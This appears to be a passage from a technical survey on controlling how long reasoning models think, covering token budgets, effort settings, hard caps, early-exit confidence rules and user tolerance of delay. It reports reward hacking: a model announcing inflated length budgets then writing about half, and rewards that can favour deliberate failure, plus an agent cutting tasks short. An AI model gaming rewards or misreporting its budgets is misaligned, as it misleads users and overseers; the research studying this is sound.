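The model learned to game this reward when the tolerance stayed at 0.5. It announced an inflated budget and then wrote close to half that amount, the shortest length that still counted. Users would have been led to expect a longer wait than they got. Li and colleagues avoided this by steadily tightening the tolerance from 6.0 to 0.1 during training.

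The variant that kept to its budgets best produced responses within 50% of the stated length 96% of the time, but within 20% only 65% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a short wait from a long one. This variant had learned the format from short solutions to easy problems, and it scored 63.5% on MATH. A variant that had learned from longer solutions scored 74.2%, but came within 50% of its budget only 78% of the time. When the researchers set the budget themselves, using numbers from 50 to 2,000, the average length rose with the budget but not one for one, so a developer would have to work out which number produces the desired length.

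It is also unclear how much of the savings came from the budgets. On GSM8K, training for correctness and format alone gave 84.6% accuracy with 1,258 tokens, almost the same as the full method's 84.1% with 1,232. The budgets made a difference on the 2025 AIME problems, where the full method cut average token use from 11,095 to 4,288 at similar accuracy.

Li and colleagues also trained their own copy of L1-Max from a different starting model. With a limit of 3,600 tokens, it averaged 572 on GSM8K but 5,214 on the AIME problems, exceeding the limit by 45% where a user would most need it. The copy may be worse than the original, but its results suggest that keeping to a limit on one set of problems is weak evidence that a model will do so on harder ones.

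### Whether a model can track its own length

To stop at 1,000 tokens, a model needs some sense of how much it has written. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *LARFT* whether a lack of this sense explains poor adherence. They trained four ordinary assistant models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using word counts rather than thinking tokens. The reward was 1 minus the size of the adherence error, with a minimum of zero. They also showed each model its own earlier responses and trained it to give the correct word count for each one.

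The counting exercise alone barely changed how well models hit requested lengths. One model's score went from 46.0 to 46.8 and another's from 40.9 to 40.7. But the exercise made length training more effective. Models that learned to count first scored 3.9 points higher after length training than models that had only the length training, and doing both at once added another 3.0 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, length training alone reduced the average deviation from the requested length from 31% to 17%, and using both reduced it to 11%.

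Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a response, and could read the response's length from as early as the second layer. As in the earlier probe studies, the model may not use this information to decide when to stop. LARFT's targets went no higher than 4,000 words, so it is unclear whether counting exercises would help a reasoning model keep to a length target over 20,000 tokens of algebra.

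Length training can also damage other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general instruction-following test fell from 85.9% to 73.4% after length training alone, but only to 81.4% when the training included the counting exercise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Software can count tokens exactly, so one alternative is to have it count for the model. The ordinary token budget and effort settings guarantee little.

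Anthropic describes its effort setting as soft guidance. Current Claude models have up to five levels, from low to max. No level guarantees that the model will think, and even at the top two it can skip thinking when it is only processing a tool's output. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer, so a test that uses only opening questions may overstate how much thinking users get later. Users can ask for more thinking with a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding", but asking for less doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5.

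Users can't set a budget for thinking alone. The only enforced limit is a cap on each response, which covers the thinking and the answer together.

OpenAI's effort setting is no stricter. The company's programming reference says that lowering the setting "can result in" fewer reasoning tokens, but doesn't guarantee it. Neither company specifies how many tokens each level uses, so there is no reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount of thinking in both companies' models.

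Adherence error doesn't apply to either setting, because neither comes with a requested number of tokens. One can instead measure how much more, if at all, a model thinks about the same question at a higher level.

For long tasks in which Claude uses tools, Anthropic also offers a countdown, in beta on most of its current models. The developer sets a total, and the system keeps telling the model how much is left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example with a budget of 100,000 tokens for checking a program's code for security problems:

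| Step | Tokens counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and a request to run a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Tool output (2,800), then more thinking and another tool request (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| Tool output (1,200), then the final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The model generated only 15,000 of the 19,000 tokens counted, so a tester who left out the tools' output would underestimate how much of the budget the task had used.

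The countdown is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The enforced cap applies separately to each request, and a task can contain many requests. A developer who needs a firm limit on a whole task therefore has to add up the tokens and stop the task when the total reaches the limit. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so the countdown isn't meant for single short questions.

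### Stopping early because of a wrong estimate

A model that paces itself may also hurry when it doesn't need to. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, in a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window (the maximum amount of text it can work with at once), even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

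Telling the model not to wrap up early helped only when the reminder came at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Switching on a version with a context window of 1 million tokens and then using no more than 200,000 of them worked well. The model behaved normally when it appeared to have that much room.

This is one company's account of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and it includes no figures for how often the problem occurred. But the workaround is close to a controlled experiment, since it kept the usable space at 200,000 tokens and changed only how much the model appeared to have. An accurate countdown should correct the model's wrong estimate of its remaining tokens. The model may still rush, because Anthropic says that thinking scales down as a task budget runs out. Anthropic suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of the tokens one's own tasks use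 without a budget, which leaves enough room for nearly all of them.

### Effort as a ceiling

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the effort setting on OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters. They gave both models six kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes, at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average amount of thinking was almost the same at low and high effort. It varied more with effort on tasks that took longer, but still much less than it varied between tasks.

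Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting puts an upper limit on thinking, while training determines how much thinking each question gets. That would explain the results, but so would a simpler account in which the setting makes the model slightly more or less likely to continue at each point. On easy questions, the model would finish before these small changes had much combined effect.

A lower effort setting could shorten reasoning by capping its length or by making the model less likely to continue. A cap should shorten only the longest runs, whereas lower odds of continuing should make most runs a little shorter. Either could lower the average, so telling them apart requires the full distribution of run lengths at each effort level, on questions hard enough to take thousands of tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra used somewhat more tokens at high effort on InfoOrgBench, but that result is consistent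 with both explanations.

### What hard caps do to accuracy

An enforced cap always keeps output within the set length, but it may reduce accuracy. The loss is greatest when thinking and the answer share one limit, because long thinking can leave no room for the answer. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems under the same caps with thinking on and off.

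| Cap on total output | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 255 | 146 |
| 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% | 460 | 152 |

They break accuracy at a cap *b* into two parts:

accuracy(*b*) = *F*(*b*) × accuracy of finished responses + (1 − *F*(*b*)) × accuracy of cut-off responses

*F*(*b*) is the share of responses that finish within the cap. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Only 31.8% of the unfinished responses were correct, even with scoring designed to recover answers from incomplete text, which brought overall accuracy to 56.9%. The low score therefore comes mainly from responses that reached the cap before finishing, and doesn't show that thinking made the model worse at arithmetic. Thinking matched non-thinking only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average,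 compared with 153 for non-thinking.

Harder problems need larger caps. On MATH-500, non-thinking mode still scored higher than thinking mode at 2,048 tokens, 68.4% to 54.8%. On GSM8K with thinking on, a 27-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 8-billion one, scoring 18.4% at 512 tokens because fewer than 1% of its responses finished. Nie and colleagues attribute this to size, but a 9-billion-parameter model scored even lower, at 15.5%. Both the 9- and 27-billion models belong to the newer Qwen3.5 generation, so the better explanation may be that this generation thinks at greater length.

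One remedy is to give thinking and the answer separate token limits. When the thinking reaches its limit, the system passes what the model has written so far to a second, non-thinking run with its own limit for the answer. On MATH-500, this scored 74.0% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens, compared with 71.0% when thinking and the answer shared a limit of that size. The system also answered easy questions without thinking, so the separate limits may not account for the whole gain.

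A score under a cap depends on more than the model and the cap. In Verma's runs, apparently with thinking off, the same Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K at 256 tokens because 59.2% of its responses hit the cap, compared with about 11% in Nie and colleagues' runs. Something else in the setup, perhaps the prompt, must have made the responses longer. At 512 tokens, Verma's figure was 92.0%, with 3.0% of responses cut off. The rule for extracting the answer from the text also matters. When Verma applied three different rules to one fixed set of responses, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

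Caps can also make comparisons between models misleading. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to think briefly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro under matched length budgets, averaging 68.3% against 54.4% on four sets of mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME problems, Gemini scored 10.0% and averaged 2,020 tokens. Two of the other large models scored zero there and averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests that every response hit a cap of that size. The small model averaged 3,276 tokens on the same problems, with a cap of 8,192. It could use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones, which a model capped near 2,000 can't do. The result is good evidence that the small model uses tokens economically, but not that it reasons better than Gemini.

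### A short test protocol

1. **Write down the promise.** Note whether the number is a target or a maximum, and whether it covers thinking alone, the whole response, or a whole task with tool output.
2. **Run the questions with no budget.** Use easy and hard questions from the intended use, and sample each several times. If the median is 2,000 tokens, test budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. A budget that nearly every response would meet anyway can't reveal whether the model follows it.
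3. **Record what happened in each run.** Keep the thinking tokens, answer tokens, reason for stopping and correctness. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens even when it hides the text.
4. **Calculate adherence error for every response.** For a target, report the median and how far the worst tenth missed by. For a maximum, report the share of responses over it and the size of the overruns. Do this separately for easy and hard questions.
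5. **Compare effort levels question by question.** Report how often the higher level produced more thinking, how much more, and how often the model skipped thinking. Include questions from late in long conversations.
6. **Check a countdown for hurrying.** Give the model the same task with two budgets that are both more than large enough. If it leaves more work undone with the smaller one, the countdown is making it stop too soon.
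7. **Test the cap last.** Leave room for the answer, count the responses that the cap cuts off, and compare the accuracy with a non-thinking run under the same cap.

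## Checking whether a model confident enough to stop is right

A token cap stops a run at a set length whether or not the model has found the answer. An early-exit rule instead stops the run when the model seems confident, which helps the user only if confident answers are usually right.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. To measure it, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

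| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by group size. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 points, or 0.065. This is lower than the 10-point gap at 95% confidence, where an early-exit rule operates.

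A low calibration error doesn't make a signal useful. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't help anyone decide when to stop.

### Why the first high reading misleads

Suppose a rule checks a trajectory up to 20 times and stops at the first high-confidence reading. The model's answer is wrong throughout, but each check has a 5% chance of showing high confidence anyway. If the checks are independent, the chance that the rule stops on a wrong answer is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their text, so the true figure would usually be between 5% and 64%.

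A confidence signal can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be unreliable at the point where the model stops. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On each of the 50 easy ones, it finds the right answer early and keeps rechecking it, which produces 19 confidence readings of 95%. On each of the 50 hard ones, it produces one reading of 95%, for a wrong answer. Of the 1,000 readings, 950 belong to right answers, so the signal is perfectly calibrated at 95%. But a rule that stops the model at the first 95% reading uses only one reading per question, so half of the answers are wrong.

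Repeated checking would do no harm if every reading gave the true chance that the answer was right, given the whole trajectory so far. Stops at 95% would then be right 95% of the time, however often the rule checked. In the example, such a signal would show 50% at the first of those readings.

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this selection effect in an image-recognition system that updates its beliefs as it considers up to 32 visual concepts. In the clean test condition, with a threshold of 50%, answers were right 61.7% of the time when confidence first crossed the threshold, compared with 74.3% among cases above the threshold at the end. With a threshold of 90%, the figures were 92.0% and 94.9%. Accuracy at the first crossing was always lower, but it never fell below the threshold, so selection doesn't necessarily make a confidence signal unreliable. However, the system isn't a reasoning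 model, and the signals used for reasoning models are much cruder.

### The signals in use

Most early-exit rules rely on trial answers, which the software gets by having the model answer from a copy of its thinking so far. If the rule doesn't trigger a stop, the model continues its original thinking, unaffected by the trial answer.

| Signal | The rule stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives the trial answer a high probability | A model can find a wrong answer very probable |
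| Agreement | Several trial answers in a row match | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Hidden-state probe | A small classifier predicts that the answer is right | The classifier needs labelled examples and may fail on new kinds of question |
| Stated confidence | The model reports a high number when asked | The number may have little to do with accuracy |

DEER, one of the early-exit methods described earlier, uses token probability. For a trial answer of *n* tokens, its confidence is

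*C* = exp( (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*) )

*C* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, *C* is 0.953, which passes a threshold of 0.95. The chance that the model would write the whole answer is only 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90, or 86%, and neither number is the chance that the answer is right.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example of misleading agreement in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in 10 years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109. The model's trial answers at seven points in its thinking were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that required two matching answers would have stopped at 99, which is Allen's age now, while one that required three would have returned the right answer.

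Agreement between trial answers is even harder to use for programming. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* that a complete trial answer can take thousands of tokens and may be impossible to compare directly with another. They tested ten early-exit methods on five models and eight benchmarks, and no method was consistently the best. The methods had particular trouble balancing accuracy against computation on programming and factual questions. Some early answers were right but poorly justified by the shortened thinking, which matters to users who want to check the reasoning.

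### How often the first exit is wrong

The most direct test of these signals is in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (May 2026). Min, Vaccarino and colleagues took complete trajectories from five models on five benchmarks (25 pairs), elicited a trial answer after every step of the thinking, and found the first point where each signal would have stopped the model. This first exit was wrong 44% of the time on average when the signal was a token probability above 0.95, and 64% of the time when it was three matching answers in a row.

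| Questions | Wrong at first exit, probability above 0.95 | Wrong at first exit, three matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.9% | 37.0% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 64.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6% | 74.6% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway. Min and colleagues found that the model later reached the right answer in 42% of the wrong exits based on probability and 55% of those based on agreement. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 19% of all first exits based on probability, and 35% of those based on agreement, stopped the model at a wrong answer when it would later have reached the right one.

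The damage also depends on how good the model is, because a stronger model has more right answers to lose. Averaged over the five benchmarks, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was wrong on 42% of questions with full thinking, and 49% of the time when it stopped as soon as the probability signal reached the threshold. For Qwen3-30B, a much stronger model, the figures were 18% and 39%. The comparison is rough because the early-stopping figures leave out questions on which the signal never reached the threshold.

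These failure rates are for signals checked at every step, and a working system may check less often. DEER checks only at certain words, such as "Wait". When Min and colleagues ran DEER, it scored 57.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 81.3% with Qwen3-30B, almost the same as the 58.0% and 81.7% with full thinking. This may be partly because models often keep reasoning after a DEER exit, as Koh and colleagues found. DynaSoR, which relies on agreement, scored 45.9% and 79.7%.

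Changing the threshold didn't fix the signals. Min and colleagues tried probability thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight matching answers, using the 7-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench and GPQA, and found no setting that was both safe and efficient.

Their own system, PUMA, considers stopping only when a small trained model judges that the latest step mostly repeats the previous one. It normally stops when the trial answers at two such points match and the token probability is above 0.98 at the first point and not much lower at the second. Removing the repetition test tripled the number of trial answers and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%. This is consistent with extra checks creating extra false alarms, though the repetition test may also pick better moments to check.

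### Why correctness probes look so much better

A year earlier, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that hidden states contain a well-calibrated signal of correctness. They split trajectories at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model find the intermediate answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece. Its calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and question set.

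This doesn't contradict Min and colleagues' results, because they scored only the first answer to meet the stopping condition, while Zhang and colleagues scored every intermediate answer. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about seven intermediate answers per problem, and about 77% of them were right. Many were presumably rechecks of an answer the model already had, like the 19 repeated readings in the invented example.

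Unlike token probability, a probe is trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues also tested their probe as a stopping rule, with little loss of accuracy. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter model at the first intermediate answer the probe scored above 0.85, the model got 88.2% of MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% without early exits.

But that test used the same kind of problem the probe was trained on. For the same model on AIME problems, calibration error was 0.10 with a probe trained on AIME, and between 0.25 and 0.31 with probes trained on other question sets. Only about 35% of this model's intermediate answers on AIME were right, so there were many more wrong answers that a probe could mistake for right ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test early exits on AIME. Their results are good evidence that models contain usable information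 about whether their answers are right, but don't show that a probe trained on easy questions can safely stop a model on hard ones.

### Setting the threshold at each check

An operator can calculate a stopping threshold from labelled questions instead of guessing it. Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) do this in *LYNX* with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold based on how a signal behaved on held-out examples. Their system checks whether to stop only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". They made the model answer at each of these cues on a set of MATH problems, and trained a probe to estimate the chance *p* that the answer was right.

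The user chooses a confidence level *c*, such as 0.95. In the paper's formula, the system stops when

1 − *p* ≤ *q*

where *q* is the value that a share *c* of the held-out cues with right answers fall at or below. At *c* = 0.95, this rule would stop at about 95% of the cues where the answer is right, but it puts no limit on stops where the answer is wrong. A higher *c* would also make the system stop more readily, the opposite of what the experiments show.

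The paper's worked example seems to use a different rule, in which the system stops only if the probe's score is high enough to exclude "wrong" as a possible label. If the threshold is set using wrong cues, this rule could limit false alarms to 5% of wrong cues. But that limit applies to each cue separately, so a trajectory with 20 independent wrong cues could again have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Akgül and colleagues claim that an answer given at an exit is right with probability at least *c*, but this doesn't follow from either rule.

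Conformal prediction also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Akgül and colleagues set their thresholds on MATH and used them on every benchmark. At *c* = 0.80, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.0% on MATH-500, which resembles the calibration data, and from 70% to 50% on the 2024 AIME problems. The AIME drop is only six problems, but we would expect a larger drop there because the threshold was set on easier questions.

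### Controlling the risk of the whole rule

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, account for repeated checks by testing the whole stopping rule. For each possible threshold, they find where the rule would first stop on each validation question and count the wrong answers at those points. The count therefore reflects every chance for a false alarm. They then add a correction for the limited number of questions and choose the least wasteful threshold whose corrected risk is below the user's target.

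The correction can be large. One standard version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) for *n* questions, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 questions and δ = 5%, this adds 17 points, so even a rule with no observed errors couldn't be shown to meet a 5% error target. With 1,000 questions, it adds about 4 points.

The system also gives up on questions that seem hopeless. It stops without an answer if confidence falls below a rising minimum:

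minimum confidence = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*w* − *sB*)))

Here *w* is the number of tokens used so far and *B* is the full budget. The minimum rises from about *l* to about *u*, and *k* and *s* control how fast and when. A model that is still unsure late in its budget therefore has to stop. Giving up also carries a risk. Wang and colleagues measure the loss as the share of the current and later checkpoints where the model would have had the right answer. If it would have been right at four of ten, the loss is 0.4. The extra rule saved little when solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one, and much more when at least half were unsolvable.

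For confident stops, the guarantee limits the share of all questions on which the system stops with a wrong answer, not the share of stops that are wrong. If the target is 5% and the system stops confidently on 100 of 1,000 questions, it could be wrong on 50 of those 100 and still meet the target. A user might reasonably expect a confident early answer to be right more than half the time.

In tests on AIME problems with 50 validation questions, the corrected thresholds kept risk below the target, while the uncorrected ones often let it go above. The correction also worked when Wang and colleagues calibrated on mathematics and tested on science questions, or the reverse. It worked less well when they calibrated on short trajectories and tested on long ones, mainly for the rule that decides when to give up.

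The guarantee also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. This assumption could fail if a model often replaces a right answer with a wrong one it is confident in. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers changed between right and wrong more often than random sampling alone would explain, so the assumption deserves checking.

Dong and colleagues control a different risk, the share of all questions that the model would get right with full thinking but gets wrong with early exit. This risk measures only the harm done by stopping, since it excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and it is an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. When they calibrated a rule on one set of questions and used it on another, the risk exceeded its 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new questions brought it back under 5% every time. They recommend regularly running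 both the rule and full thinking on a labelled sample of real requests to see when to recalibrate.

### Betting against a false alarm

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to avoid calibration data altogether. An e-process works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavourable unless there is something to detect. The gambler starts with 1 and, after each chunk of thinking, updates the wealth:

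new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × φ)

In their system, φ is the current signal minus its own slow-moving average, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 0.5, fixed before the new signal arrives. If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, expected wealth can't grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often it is checked. With α = 0.05, the rule stops when wealth reaches 20. If φ and λ were both 0.5 for every chunk, that would take 14 chunks. A second e-process detects a falling signal and makes the system give up.

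This solves the problem of repeated checks for false alarms about the signal, but not about the answer. The version that worked best uses agreement as the signal, measured as the number of consecutive matching trial answers, up to eight. If a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, agreement does rise, and the system stops with that answer without violating the guarantee. Min and colleagues' results suggest this happens often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that α doesn't limit the rate of wrong answers, and recommend adding a calibration step for anyone who needs such a limit.

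Lowering α reduced wrong stops in the tests, so α can be used to control them even though its value isn't an error rate. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the system's best accuracy with at most half the tokens was 57.4%, compared with 72.6% for full thinking.

### Whether a natural stop means the answer is right

The simplest signal is the model's own decision to stop, which Nie and colleagues call a free confidence signal. In their capped runs on GSM8K, described earlier, responses that finished on their own were far more accurate than those cut off. With a cap of 256 tokens, only 1.4% of responses finished, and all of them were right.

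Natural stopping is probably a useful sign of correctness mostly because responses to easy questions finish first. If the cap were high enough for every response to finish, accuracy among natural stops would equal the model's overall accuracy. The internal trigger discussed earlier also gives no reason to expect a model to stop naturally only after reaching a right answer.

A fairer test compares trajectories on the same question. *Concise-9B* (2026) did this with pairs in which one trajectory was right and the other wrong. On a set of hard problems, the shorter trajectory was right in 60% of 387 pairs, with a confidence interval of 54% to 65%. On another set, the same model's shorter trajectory was right in 54% of pairs, and the interval included 50%. So for a given question, stopping sooner is only weak evidence of being right.

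Whether a model stops on its own can still help decide which questions need more work. With thinking switched off, 88.8% of the GSM8K responses finished within 256 tokens, and 94.4% of those were right. Nie and colleagues' system accepts these answers and uses thinking only for the rest. A user could reasonably accept a 5.6% error rate for schoolwork but not for a drug dose.

### Whether longer thinking improves stated confidence

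Studies seem to disagree about whether thinking improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 settings, including on knowledge questions where both were similarly accurate. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their thinking went on.

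*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), by contrast, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on statements from climate reports grew from 6 to 21.3 points as its thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model was estimating how confident experts were in each statement, not judging its own answers.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every effort level. Moving from low to high effort raised calibration error on these questions by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so more thinking made the models more confident in their wrong answers. The sample leaves out every question that extra thinking helped them solve, so this result doesn't show that their calibration got worse overall.

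More thinking can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap at a given thinking budget as average confidence minus accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while confidence rises from 65% to 80%, the gap grows from 5 points to 15. *ThinkJev* (2026) reports that confidence calculated from a model's logits grew faster than accuracy as the model thought for longer. A single correction therefore couldn't work for every thinking length. An early-exit rule checks confidence at many lengths, so a threshold that is safe after 500 tokens may be too low after 5,000.

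Long natural thinking can instead lower confidence. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer trajectories tended to have lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration got modestly worse beyond 10,000 tokens in small models, but not in R1, whose confidence fell more sharply. Needing to think for a long time about a hard question may be good evidence that the answer is wrong, while a larger budget on a question the model can't answer may only produce more arguments for a mistake. That would explain much of the disagreement, but no study here tests it directly.

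### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. The best-known method, RLCR, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). After thinking, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest when it reports *q* = *p*, and equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

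*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward deliberate failure. A model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, even if it reports its confidence honestly. It would score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and RLCR improved it. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) later found that this kind of training involves a trade-off between accuracy and calibration as the weight on the confidence penalty changes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed on practical datasets that models can exploit some rewards that combine correctness with confidence. *RL-ARC*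 (2026) extends this kind of training by using stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

RLCR trains the confidence a model reports after it has finished thinking, but an early-exit rule needs good confidence readings while the model is still thinking. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin* trains confidence at intermediate points, rewarding higher confidence where the model is more likely to go on to solve the problem. It doesn't require the number to match the actual chance of success. This could help a rule distinguish better stopping points from worse ones, but an operator would still need labelled questions to find out how often the model is right at a given confidence level.

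## Estimating what more thinking is worth to the user

A user who knows how likely an answer is to be right still has to decide whether a better one is worth waiting for. The net-value formula introduced at the start depends on how much the user values a right answer and how much they lose by waiting, and testing the model alone can't measure either. Researchers have tried to estimate them by studying how people react to slower answers and decisions that have to meet a deadline. When companies change how much their models think by default, they also learn from how users react.

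### What people do when answers are slow

Hard questions take longer and also get different answers, so comparing users' reactions to long and short waits doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, November 2026) offers a way to separate that effect from these differences. Its main data are 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a French government website where a visitor sends one prompt to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer.

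For each answer, they calculated how much longer it took than usual for that model and that amount of text. All of a model's answers tended to slow down on days when its provider was busy, so they used this congestion to isolate delays that had nothing to do with the question. They measured congestion by how slowly the same model answered other visitors that day.

Voters did not detectably favor slower answers. The congestion-based estimate for doubling the wait ranges from a 5.4-point drop to a 1.4-point rise in the chance of winning, which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate penalty. In the full data, each doubling of the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question by 1.3 points, from an average of 23.1%. Votes can't fully measure this harm, because a delay that affects both answers gives neither an advantage.

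The pattern behind the 1.3-point average is uneven. Across the fastest eight tenths of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, follow-up rates differed from the fastest tenth's by less than half a point. Compared with the fastest tenth, rates were 0.9 points lower in the next tenth, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth, with a median of 111 seconds. Chen and colleagues ranked conversations by how slow they were for their kind, so these times are only a rough guide. Still, the results suggest that a constant penalty per thousand tokens is too simple. Waiting for the first thousand tokens may bother a user very little, but waiting for another thousand may bother them a lot if the wait is already long.

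The evidence that waiting itself caused the drop is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The estimate based only on congestion is similar, at about 1.4 points per doubling, but it is barely distinguishable from zero, and no longer is when the analysis allows for congestion that lasts several days.

The researchers also examined 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service that collected conversations with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. Slower replies again made people less likely to continue. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, perhaps because the median reply took only 6 seconds. The congestion-based effect was clear for GPT-3.5 models but not for the newer GPT-4-class models, so these replies add little evidence about how people use today's reasoning models.

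Users may also skip a follow-up question because they already have what they need. Converting the 1.3 points into cents would require knowing how much the missing questions would have been worth to those users.

### When a delay improves the impression

The laboratory study *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer wait can make answers seem better. Its 240 participants used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. The software held back the first word of every answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the text at a fixed speed.

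On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but a 20-second wait brought no clear benefit over either. Their trust and the number of prompts they sent didn't change with the wait. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

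These results are compatible with the field study. The participants earned $4 for completing three tasks, so they had a reason to continue that visitors to compar:IA lacked. The delays also differed, since Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while congestion affected the total time to a complete answer. A reasoning model's thinking usually delays the first word, so the laboratory delay resembles it more closely in that respect.

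Neither delay involved extra thinking, however. In the laboratory, the software held back text that GPT-4o had already begun to write, and on compar:IA the servers were busy. The studies therefore measure how people respond to waiting itself. The laboratory ratings also suggest that satisfaction scores could mislead anyone using them to decide how long a model should think, because part of any improvement may come from the delay.

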